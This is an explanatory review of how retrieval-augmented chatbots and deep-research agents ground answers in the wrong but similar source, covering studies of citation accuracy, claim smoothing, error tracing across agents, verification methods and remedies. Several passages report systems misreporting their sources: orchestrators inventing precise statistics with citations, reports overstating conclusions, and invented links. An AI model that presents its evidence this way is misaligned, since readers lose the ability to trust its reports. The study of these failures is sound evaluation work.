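| First note | Writes "Tarrow Freight, Perth: 410 drivers, run by Dana Whitlock" | The link ends in .com.au |
| Later searches | Searches for "Dana Whitlock Tarrow Freight accidents" and finds news reports | The reports name Australian roads |
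| Later notes | Writes "three serious accidents since 2022, one fine of $80,000" | The dollar sign |
| Report | Writes "The company has had three serious accidents since 2022" | Only the cited pages |

The later sources agree with the first one because the query included Whitlock's name, and that name brings up only the Australian company. The agent could mistake this agreement for confirmation. By the last stage, the notes mention Perth and the question mentions Perth, Scotland, but the agent writing the report has little to suggest that these are different places.

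A reviewer agent may not help. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out that reviewers often work from the same evidence as the writer, so they check the draft for consistency but miss earlier errors. The paper also relays a real case of entity-attribution failure, where evidence about one subject is applied to another. A chemistry system called ChemCrow planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers about different catalysts or starting materials. Rasheed and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

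### The wrong snooker match

For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues recorded 2,790 runs by agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one run, the agent had to find the total points scored in a snooker match described by the players' high-scoring breaks, the year the loser turned professional and the referee's career.

The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final, between Zhao Xintong and Luca Brecel, before checking all these details. It correctly found that Zhao had turned professional in 2016. That date was in the right range for the loser, but Zhao had won. The agent then spent several steps researching the referee instead of considering other matches, and it never found the right one.

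Annotators marked each step in which an agent made or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement, and found at least one such step in 67.7% of runs. Only 2.9% of search steps contained an error, compared with 60.5% of steps in which the agent made a decision, such as choosing between candidates. The low rate for search steps doesn't show that the searches were nearly always good, because annotators did not count failed searches or tentative ideas as errors. Most errors could therefore appear only once the agent had committed to something.

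Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault. But runs with some rarer faults, such as searching among the wrong candidates or sticking with an early one, were more likely to fail.

How much early searches matter depends on the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorted failed runs by the earliest stage at which the agent could no longer recover. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find, about 78% of failed runs had become unrecoverable while the agent was still looking for a direction, compared with about 6% on GAIA, a set of more general tasks for AI assistants.

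*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) uses the term "propagation hallucination" for later actions that build on earlier hallucinated content. The Tarrow Freight error spreads in the same way, but the facts the agent passes on are true.

### When another search repairs the mistake

A search for Tarrow Freight's company registration in Scotland might return a different address and director, which would give the agent a reason to check which company the user meant. Another search about Whitlock would only add evidence about the Australian company. To correct the mistake, the agent also needs the word "Scotland" to still be in its input, and it has to discard its notes.

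Agents sometimes recover from errors. Wang and colleagues found at least one error in 36.9% of the runs they recorded as successful. This isn't a recovery rate, because the annotators did not count mistakes that the agent corrected, and some agents may have reached the right answer without noticing the problem.

Searching more doesn't reliably improve citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the share of cited claims that the source supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the links still worked, and more than 92% of the pages were on topic. The researchers suggest that the models had too much information to combine accurately.

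Some of the drop could come from the program that matches claims to citations, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If more searching led to longer passages with fewer citations, the score would fall even if the citations were right for the sentences next to them. The test also didn't measure whether the extra searches helped the agents identify the right subject.

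### Tracing a mistake to one agent

Hirsch and colleagues developed a way to find out which agent in a chain introduced a mistake. A language model compares each sentence an agent wrote with that agent's own input and looks for four faults, in this order:

- Hallucination: the input doesn't fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the support comes from material that had no citation.
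- Uncited output: the input had citations, but the sentence has none.
- Insufficient citations: the sentence leaves out a citation that it needs.

The researchers trace an error in the finished report by starting with a sentence that its citations don't support and testing whether the agent that wrote it was faithful to its input. If it was, they test the agent that supplied that input, and keep working back until they find a fault or reach the original page.

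They applied this to three leading open-source systems, using 20 questions. The last column shows the share of errors in the finished reports that are hallucinations. The rest are citation mistakes.

| System | Models | Sentences supported by their citations | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | GPT-5.2, with the smaller Nemotron Nano 30B as researcher | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
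| MS-Agent | GPT-5, with GPT-5 mini and nano for earlier stages | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | gpt-oss-20b throughout | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited its own internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often made up precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them. Hirsch and colleagues think the types of error are explained more by how strong the models are than by how the agents are arranged, but they did not test this by swapping the models.

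AI-Q's orchestrator looks worse in the table than when tested alone. In the separate tests, it made mistakes in 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researchers. The table gives a different picture partly because many of the researchers' sentences never reach the report. The tracing also starts from the end and stops at the first fault, so if a researcher and the orchestrator both mishandle a claim, only the orchestrator's mistake counts. Leung and colleagues instead attributed each RAG error to the earliest stage that had gone wrong.

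In one AI-Q run, the search service's summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data through joint databases. None of the retrieved pages contained this claim. A researcher agent copied it into its notes with links to real articles, and the orchestrator included a milder version in the report. In another run, a researcher agent attributed pension fund figures from other documents to an OECD survey.

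Neither case is retrieval substitution, because the Space Force claim was made up and the pension figures had the wrong citation. The method would also probably find nothing wrong with the sentence about Tarrow Freight's accidents, because the cited pages support it and every agent was faithful to its input.

The automatic labels matched human ones for 76% of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q, so small differences between agents may not mean much.

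### Conclusions that are too strong

Reports can also misrepresent their sources by making the evidence look more settled than it is, which Singha Roy and colleagues call claim smoothing. A smoothed claim is a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the several pieces of evidence behind it justify as a whole, though at least some of them support part of it.

The SmoothScore measure first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one agent searches the report's cited documents for supporting evidence, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The system groups this evidence by topic, and a judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing, and 4 or more counts as severe.

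The table gives results for ResearcherBench, the largest of the four question sets. The GPT and Claude models used web search, and the last three systems are dedicated research agents.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
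| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The exact percentages depend on a difficult judgement. When the judge model scored a conclusion 3 or higher, a human annotator did too only 62% of the time, although the two scores were within one point of each other for 93% of all conclusions tested.

Reading too little seems to be part of the cause. The researchers gave Luna the full text of the documents it had cited, with instructions to match the strength of its claims to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12%, and for Sonnet 5 it fell from 61% to 25%. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced the share as much. Within any one system, the number of documents a report cited had almost no relationship with smoothing, so the study doesn't show that more searching makes smoothing worse.

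One form of smoothing, which Singha Roy and colleagues call scope expansion, overlaps with retrieval substitution. For example, one report claimed that a type of image model is generally more efficient and easier to adapt, but the report's sources showed some of these advantages only in particular comparisons. Other smoothed claims combine techniques that nobody had tested together, or describe a problem as solved when the sources report only progress. The researchers don't give a separate rate for each form.

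SmoothScore would also miss the mistake about Tarrow Freight, because it compares conclusions only with the documents a report cites.

### Claims from pages the answer doesn't cite

Amani and colleagues split chatbots' answers into atomic claims and looked for support for each one in the cited pages, then in the other pages the search returned. The answers came from the donated conversations and from 1,000 prompts they sent to newer models.

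Roughly 15–20% or more of the claims could not be tied to any retrieved page. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims, depending on the platform and setting, were supported only by pages that the answer did not cite.

The claims with no supporting page may have come from the models' memory, though some may have had a source that changed or became unavailable after the conversation. These claims were also less accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, GPT-4o mini, an older model, gave them an average score of 2.84 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them.

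These results show missing support and missing citations, not the use of neighbouring sources. An uncited page could be the right one. But if a chatbot takes a fact from the wrong Tarrow Freight's website without citing the site, the reader loses the best chance of noticing the mistake.

### Citations in commercial research agents

The most detailed comparison of commercial products is now more than a year old. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search engines and deep research agents on 303 questions, with results as of 27 August 2025. Just over half the questions were about debated issues, and experts in various fields contributed the rest.

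A judge model compared every statement in an answer with every source the product listed. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement, the same idea as citation precision in the 2023 audit of search engines. A statement relevant to the question counts as unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it, including sources the answer doesn't cite.

| Product | Sources per answer | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
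|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 50.3% | 53.6% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy as 40–80%. The 40% figure seems to come from Gemini, which scores 50.3% in their table but 40.3% in their text. GPT-5's deep research version did much better than GPT-5 with ordinary web search, which had a citation accuracy of 31.4%, but the two versions may differ in more than the number of searches.

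Perplexity's figures are puzzling. Its answers had about 30 statements and six citations each, so at 58% citation accuracy, three or four citations per answer should have been accurate. Yet almost none of its relevant statements had support from any source. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The judge's decisions about support also correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62). The large gap between GPT-5 and the other products is probably real, but the exact percentages need caution.

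Onweller and colleagues tested newer models in their own research agent. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on the claim's topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate and GPT-5 Mini the lowest. As in the audits of search engines, a claim taken from a neighbouring source could count as either supported or unsupported.

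Dead links are a separate problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) classed a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this test, 10.7% of links from two deep research agents were invented, compared with 4.8% from eight models with ordinary search. The difference comes entirely from Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent, which had a rate of 13.3% and supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, below the average for ordinary search. These figures don't measure how often models cite neighbouring sources, which have working links.

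### Tests of newer systems

Researchers have tested several 2026 models, but mainly for other faults. The October 2026 study of claim smoothing includes GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Onweller and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for unsupported citations. The runs that Wang and colleagues examined for wrong candidates all used 2025 models. None of these studies reports how often a newer agent settles on the wrong person, company or event and writes an otherwise accurate report about it.

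## How can a misgrounded answer be detected?

Most automatic checks compare an answer with its cited source. To catch retrieval substitution, a checker also has to compare the source with the question. Common tools skip this step or test only whether the source is on the right topic.

### The standard check

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement.
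2. Find the passage that the answer cites for each claim.
3. Run an entailment check, in which a model decides whether the claim follows from the passage.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims to get a score.

*eTracer* (2026) attaches both supporting and contradicting evidence to each claim. In *SEVA* (2026), a model decides whether a single claim is attributable to a single source. In one example, the claim is that a study involved 500 participants from 12 countries, but according to the source there were 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The model accepts the number of people, rejects the number of countries, and labels the claim "Not Attributable".

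The check can only find a conflict if the conflicting detail is in the claim. Suppose someone asks, "How well does drug X prevent migraine in adults?" The search returns a trial of drug Y, and the system replies, "It works well for many people. In a six-month trial, 43% of patients had half as many migraine days." The trial did find this, but for drug Y. The verdict on the second sentence depends on whether the splitting step names drug X in the claim.

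| Claim that the checker receives | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In a six-month trial, 43% of patients had half as many migraine days. | Supported | The source contains every detail |
| It halved migraine days for 43% of patients in a six-month trial. | Probably supported | "It" could mean drug Y |
| Drug X halved migraine days for 43% of patients in a six-month trial. | Not supported | The source names only drug Y |

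With the first wording, the whole answer could score 100%, because the trial also supports the vague remark that "it" works well.

### Putting the subject back

Some tools try to fill in what each claim leaves out before checking it. *CREDENCE* (2026) flags claims whose subject is only a pronoun and replaces the pronoun with the name, such as "He" with "Albert Einstein". This wouldn't help with the migraine answer, because drug X's name appears only in the question.

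*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) comes closer to a solution. Its instructions let the model use the question to work out what an answer refers to, so the reply "John" to "Who is CEO?" becomes the claim that John is CEO. In *TriQua* (2026), a judge model checks each finished claim in isolation for phrases such as "the study" that don't identify which study. But the user's question is an optional input, and without it, nothing in the judge's input shows that the answer should be about drug X.

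Even a complete claim can pass a check against its source when it shouldn't. If the system had replied, "Drug Y halved migraine days for 43% of patients," the claim would match the source in every detail. The reader might assume drug Y was another name for drug X, since many medicines have both a brand name and a chemical name.

Scoring the source's relevance separately may not help either. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives an example in which a calculus textbook page passes the relevance test because it covers the right topic, Taylor series. A trial of a different migraine drug would probably pass a similar test.

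### Comparing the question, the claim and the source

A fuller check compares all three on the details that distinguish neighbouring sources:

1. Record the entity, date, scope, speaker and version that the question requires. Leave a field open if the question doesn't specify it.
2. Record the same five fields for each claim. Fill in pronouns and phrases such as "the drug" from the rest of the answer, and then from the question, as a reader would.
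3. Record the fields for the source. If the passage leaves one blank, look at the document's title, date and headings.
4. Match different names for the same thing, such as a medicine's brand name and chemical name.
5. Compare the question with the claim, the claim with the source, and the question with the source. Mark each field as a match, a conflict or unknown.
6. Run the entailment check on the completed claim.
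7. Flag the answer if a required field conflicts, unless the answer openly explains the difference. Send unknown fields to a person or to another search.

The table applies this to the migraine answer, with some invented details about the trial.

| Field | Question | Claim as written | Source | Question against source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Drug X | Not stated | Drug Y | Conflict |
| Date | Open | Not stated | 2019 | No conflict |
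| Scope | Adults | Patients | Adults aged 18 to 65 | Match |
| Speaker | Open | Not stated | The trial's investigators | No conflict |
| Version | Open | Not stated | Monthly injection | No conflict |

A checker that compares only the claim as written with the source would find no conflict in any row. It also has to look at the question to see the conflict.

This method is limited when a question leaves fields open. The question about Indian sailors did not specify the year or the method of counting, so a checker could only have noted that the answer should give the year. No study seems to have tested all five fields together, so the error rate of the full procedure is unknown.

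Tests on some of the fields suggest that the instructions to the judge matter. For *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of claims about the same cited passage, one that the passage justified and one that was slightly too strong. One passage described a trial in children with a type of prolonged seizure, and the stronger claim applied the result to patients in general. Other pairs changed the date, the degree of certainty or the precision of a number, or turned an association into a cause.

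Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 198 pairs. When the prompt contained a standard question about support, they failed to give the justified claim a higher score in 47.2% of comparisons. The failure rate fell to 24.5% when the prompt also told them to consider how strong a claim the evidence justified. Listing the five kinds of overstatement did not reduce it further, and listing irrelevant criteria gave a rate of 50.9%.

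The 47.2% failure rate includes ties, so the judges preferred the wrong claim less often than that. The researchers left out claims about the wrong entity, which they consider a different kind of fault, so their results apply to the date and scope fields but not to the confusion between drugs X and Y.

### How accurate is a check of the entity?

Caruzzo and colleagues tested a check for entity-attribution failure, in which the cited evidence does not apply to the entity in the question. The check flagged 98.7% of these errors (its recall), and 97.0% of the answers it flagged contained one (its precision). Both figures were measured against human labels, with a statistical adjustment for sampling. According to the researchers, no existing evaluation framework includes this check.

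Precision depends on how common the error is. In the deployed medical system that Caruzzo and colleagues examined, 7.8% of answers had the error, or 78 in 1,000. With a recall of 98.7%, the check would catch about 77 of them. At 97% precision, it would also wrongly flag about 2 of the 922 sound answers, a false-alarm rate of about 0.26%.

The same calculation works for other rates. If π is the share of answers with the error, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate:

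precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

| Share of answers with the error | Errors in 1,000 answers | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | 78 | 77.0 | 2.4 | 97% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 2.6 | 79% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 28% |

Precision falls because there are fewer errors to catch but about as many sound answers that could be wrongly flagged. At a 1% error rate, the check would still be useful, since a person would need to read only 12 or 13 flagged answers out of 1,000 to find nearly all the errors.

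The table is an illustration. It assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in every setting, and that Caruzzo and colleagues measured precision on answers with an error rate of 7.8%. Their abstract doesn't give the error rate for those answers. If half of them contained the error, a precision of 97.0% would imply a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Precision would then be about 73% for the deployed system and about 25% where only 1% of answers contain the error.

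The check may also work better for drugs than for other subjects, because two drugs usually have different names, while two people or companies can share one. A checker that compared only names would accept a page about Abe Lincoln the president as a source for a question about Abe Lincoln the musician.

### Separating search faults from writing faults

Flagging an answer as misgrounded doesn't show whether the search or the generator needs fixing. To distinguish the two, *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) checks whether any retrieved passage contains the correct answer and whether the system's reply follows the passages. A program does the first check by comparing each passage with a reference answer. For the second, a judge model scores the reply from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.7 or more counts as following the passages.

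The researchers tested this on 59 questions about US guidelines for preventive healthcare. The system used Llama-3.1-8B and retrieved three passages per question. The researchers report three of the shares, and the one in the last row is the remainder.

| Group | Do the passages contain the answer? | Does the reply follow the passages? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective use | Yes | Yes | 49.2% |
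| Information blindness | Yes | No | 8.5% |
| Lucky guess | No | Yes | 33.9% |
| Correct rejection | No | No | 8.5% |

The system answered 71% of the questions correctly, but the passages it retrieved contained the answer for only 57.6%, so some of the correct answers must have come from the model's memory or from chance. The average score for following the passages was 0.84, which would look reassuring by itself.

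Sivakumar and colleagues' "lucky guess" and "effective use" groups together contain 49 replies, but 71% accuracy means that only about 42 of all 59 replies were correct, so at least seven of the 49 were wrong. Unless all of those were in the "effective use" group, some "lucky guess" replies were wrong, although the researchers describe them as correct. A wrong reply that closely follows passages without the right answer may well be a retrieval substitution, so the "lucky guess" group is a good place to look for such cases. The researchers did not count them separately.

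The method needs a reference answer for every question, so developers can use it to test a system but not to check a live reply. Its test for whether a passage contains the answer is also loose. A passage can count if it shares 80% of the answer's words or has a sentence with a similar meaning, so last year's version of a guideline could easily pass.

### Using the model's attention

Most of these checks need a second model. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, instead use signals that the generator produces as it writes. Their method, ClinTrace, relies on attention, the numerical weights that a model gives to earlier text when it chooses each new token (a word or part of a word). It works as follows:

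1. Split the source document into sentences.
2. For each token the model writes, average its attention to every source token across all parts of the network.
3. Add up this attention within each source sentence. The sentence with the highest total becomes the token's likely source, and that total becomes its score.
4. Combine the token scores into a score for each written sentence, for example by averaging them.
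5. Withhold the sentences with the lowest scores, or mark them for review.

The reasoning is that a model tends to concentrate its attention on particular source sentences when it reports them, and to spread its attention more widely when it makes something up. Yan and colleagues tested this on summaries of radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled each piece of a summary as supported or not.

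The results depended on which model wrote the summaries. The scores had an AUROC of 0.77 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has medical training, and 0.59 for Qwen3-8B, a general model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen supported sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen3-8B, measuring how similar each sentence was to the source did better (0.70). The researchers attribute the difference between the models to medical training, but the models also come from different generations of the Qwen family.

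Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of HuatuoGPT's output raised the share that was supported from 61.7% of all the output to 72.6% of what remained. For the 3,000 labelled pieces of text, that would mean withholding 600, of which roughly 490 were unsupported and 110 were supported. About 660 unsupported pieces would remain.

ClinTrace would probably miss the migraine error. A model that copies drug Y's result is likely to concentrate its attention on the sentence containing it, so the reply would get a high score. Yan and colleagues tested the method without search, using only summaries of the document the model was supposed to use. The method could help a reviewer find the sentence about drug Y, but attention doesn't prove that a sentence influenced the answer. Removing the sentence and running the model again is a more direct test.

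### Do model judges agree with people?

Model judges seem accurate in some studies. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with a human annotator on 90.1–95.0% of about 100 claims. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify citation failures and compared its classifications with the majority view of three annotators. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.788 and 0.879.

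Other studies found less agreement. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims and agreed with the model 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers did not consider fully supported. Some claims were hard to interpret, and excluding the system that produced many of them raised agreement to 75%.

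The largest of these comparisons used answers from TREC 2024, an evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on 6,742 pairs of sentences and cited passages. GPT-4o and the human judge each labelled the passage as giving full, partial or no support, and their labels matched 56% of the time. On another 4,165 pairs, people saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, and agreement was 72%, though some of them may have deferred to the model.

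Some of the disagreements came from mistakes by the human judges. Another person judged a sample of 537 disagreements without seeing the earlier labels. For the pairs that people had originally judged without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first human judge 31% of the time. The human judges had sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage, while GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence. GPT-4o and the human judges still ranked the 45 competing systems in a similar order, so a judge that is unreliable on single sentences may be good enough for comparing systems.

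This agreement does not show that a judge can catch retrieval substitution. GPT-4o's prompt contained only the sentence and the passage. The human judges received the same two texts, though they worked through one topic at a time and probably knew the question. If neither GPT-4o nor the human judges compare the source with the question, they can agree on "full support" for drug Y's result.

Evidence on judges that are given the question is mixed. The best judge that Joren and colleagues tested matched 93% of human labels on whether a text had enough information to answer a question. But in the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), the best automatic relevance judgements agreed with human ones only 30–34% of the time. The TREC requests were several sentences long, which probably made relevance harder to judge than for a short factual question.

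Adding more judges may not help. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a vote among models with different standards still needs a set of correct labels to set the right standard. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* found no significant difference between eight judges on whether sources supported claims, across 624 pairs. However, six models supplied the reference labels, so the study measured agreement with other models rather than with people, and it does not establish that a cheap judge is as good as an expensive one. Those six models disagreed most often about relevance, typically when a source was on the right topic but factually wrong.

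### Several papers from one trial

Sources that agree may not be independent. One clinical trial often leads to several papers, such as a main report and a later subgroup analysis. If a checker counts each paper as a separate study, the evidence looks stronger than it is.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this mistake. One test used the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency. The researchers gave the model the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then asked which of two other papers came from an independent trial: a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of another trial, ARISE. GPT-5.5 correctly chose the ARISE report in all ten attempts.

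In separate requests, GPT-5.5 received one of the papers and then had to judge the combined evidence. In all five attempts, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration. It made the same mistake with two other drug treatments, although it could again tell the trials apart when asked directly. It also recognised exact copies of a paper, so the problem was specific to different papers from the same trial.

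GPT-5.5 did better when instructed to group papers by trial. In two further cases, it over-credited the second paper in four of five attempts without the instruction. With the instruction, it never did, and it still credited the independent trials. The instruction made no difference for two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. The study covers only 14 hand-picked medical cases, and repeated attempts on the same case are weak evidence of how common the error is.

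GPT-5.5 did better on scope. In three of the cases, the researchers added a positive result that fell outside the claim's scope, and GPT-5.5 correctly disregarded it each time. For instance, one claim was about the cancer drug olaparib as first-line maintenance treatment, while the added paper covered patients who had relapsed. GPT-5.5 can evidently compare scope when the claim states it clearly, which is a reason to complete each claim before judging it.

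Recognising a trial does not ensure that the judge counts it correctly, which is another reason to record each comparison as a separate step. A program can then enforce the result, for example by counting each trial once, instead of relying on the judge to do so. For the migraine question, three papers on drug Y's trial would count as one trial, and none would answer a question about drug X.

### Do readers notice?

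People rarely look at citations, and often trust an answer more just because it has them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted each reply. Each participant saw replies with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search had found for the reply, and others got citations taken at random from other people's questions.

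Citations raised trust even when they were random, though random ones raised it less. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 replies that had any (9.8%), and a check meant only hovering over a citation to see its web address. They would probably have read the cited page even less often.

Participants had less trust in replies they checked. This doesn't prove that checking reduced their trust, because people may check when they already have doubts. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the replies about as much as replies with no citations. That is encouraging, but a random citation is easy to spot from its address, whereas the address of a page about drug Y's migraine trial would look suitable for a question about drug X.

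A larger experiment found even less sensitivity to bad citations. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Broken, invalid or made-up reference links increased trust about as much as valid ones. The increase was larger for people with less education. Participants who trusted AI search more spent less time evaluating the results.

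Li and Aral also highlighted the parts of an answer in which the AI had high or low confidence. Both kinds of highlighting lowered trust, so a label meant to reassure readers about sound information can make them trust it less. Neither experiment used accurate citations to neighbouring sources, which should be harder to notice than random or broken ones.

### Checking one answer by hand

A reader with a single answer can make most of the same comparisons in a few minutes:

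1. Before looking at the citation, note what the question requires: who or what, when, which place or group, whose statement, and which version.
2. Open the cited page. The short extract in a search result may leave out the date or the name.
3. Search the page for the name in the question before searching for the figure in the answer. The figure will usually be there even if the page is about something else.
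4. Read the sentence containing the figure, along with the nearest heading and the page's date, and compare them with the notes from step 1.
5. If the answer attributes a statement to someone, check who made it.
6. If a second source agrees, check that it doesn't rely on the same trial, press release or news report.
7. If a detail is missing or different, search again with that detail in the query. If nothing turns up, treat the question as unanswered.

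## What reduces the error, and at what cost?

Developers can act before the model writes its answer, while it writes, or afterwards. Adding document summaries to passages makes the wrong document less likely to reach the model. Other remedies apply after a wrong document has reached it. Researchers designed most of these for irrelevant passages or unsupported claims in general, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well they work against neighbouring sources.

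### Grading documents and searching again

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, added a check between the search and the generator. A small language model scores each retrieved document against the question, from −1 to 1, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

- If at least one document scores above the upper threshold, the system splits the documents into short strips and keeps the relevant ones.
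- If every document scores below the lower threshold, the system discards them all and searches the web with a reworded query.
- In all other cases, it combines the trimmed documents with web results.

On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, this method answered 54.9% correctly with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Ordinary RAG scored 50.5%, or 52.2% with web results added. When the method did not trim the documents, its accuracy fell to 49.8%, below ordinary RAG.

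The grader classified 84.3% of the retrievals correctly. However, its training examples of relevant passages came from the Wikipedia article on each question's subject, so a passage about the right company but the wrong year would count as relevant by that standard.

*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) reports a similar gain with a newer generator, from 51.4% to 54.4% in a single run. Yalavarthi also estimated how much each word contributed to the grader's score in nine cases, and names contributed most. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of Feilden's own article and lowered that of a text about mitochondria. Nine cases are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the grader's training. Such a grader should often reject a trial of drug Y when the question is about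 drug X, but it could easily accept a page about a namesake or last year's version of a report. On 40 questions about people's religion, the grader usually approved the passages, but the system answered only 5% correctly. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages were on topic but did not contain the answer.

Searching again can also make matters worse. In the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues, the extra searches made models less likely to admit that information was missing, and raised accuracy on answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) sorted unanswerable questions by what the search had returned. Six models declined to answer only 16–20% of them when all the evidence seemed to support an answer, compared with 89–99% when all of it suggested that the question couldn't be answered.

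Some systems don't allow the model to abstain. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) repairs failed answers by searching again, but its prompt for the final turn requires an answer. If the model has found only a neighbouring source by then, it has to use that source or guess.

### When the page is too general

A second lookup may work better if the system knows which detail is missing. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studies mismatches of scope, in which an accurate medical page names a family of diseases but the question asks for a particular one. For example, a page says that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia, but the expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia.

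The models chose from five diseases and "Not enough information to tell". The table gives the results for two sizes of the same model.

| Model | What the page names | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Only the family | 26.5% | 18.1% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Neither the disease nor its family | 13.8% | 2.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Only the family | 24.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% |
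| Qwen2.5 14B | Neither the disease nor its family | 11.9% | 2.5% | 85.6% |

The two kinds of page came with different questions, so the researchers also edited pages that named the right disease. Replacing the disease's name with the name of its family made models 17.4 percentage points less likely to decline to answer than deleting the sentence that named it. Neither filtering answers by the model's confidence nor instructing the model to decline when the page names only a broad category solved the problem.

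The researchers then tried looking up the family in MONDO, a database that groups diseases. When the system had the correct family, the list of members included the right answer 98.5% of the time. But matching names on the page identified the correct family in only 19.8% of cases, and asking a model to choose raised this to 30.0%. The full procedure recovered the right disease for 26.8% of the facts, so it can't yet replace abstention.

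### Training on irrelevant passages

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, trained a model to ignore passages that don't help. In one of their examples, Llama-2-13B answered the question "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?" correctly from memory, but incorrectly when given a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper.

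One way to reduce the error is to train the model on questions and their correct answers, each paired with a top-ranked passage, a low-ranked passage or a passage from a different question. In one study, a thousand questions were enough for this training. On Natural Questions, the trained model scored 45.7% with Google's top result, while a model five times larger scored at most 42.4% without the training.

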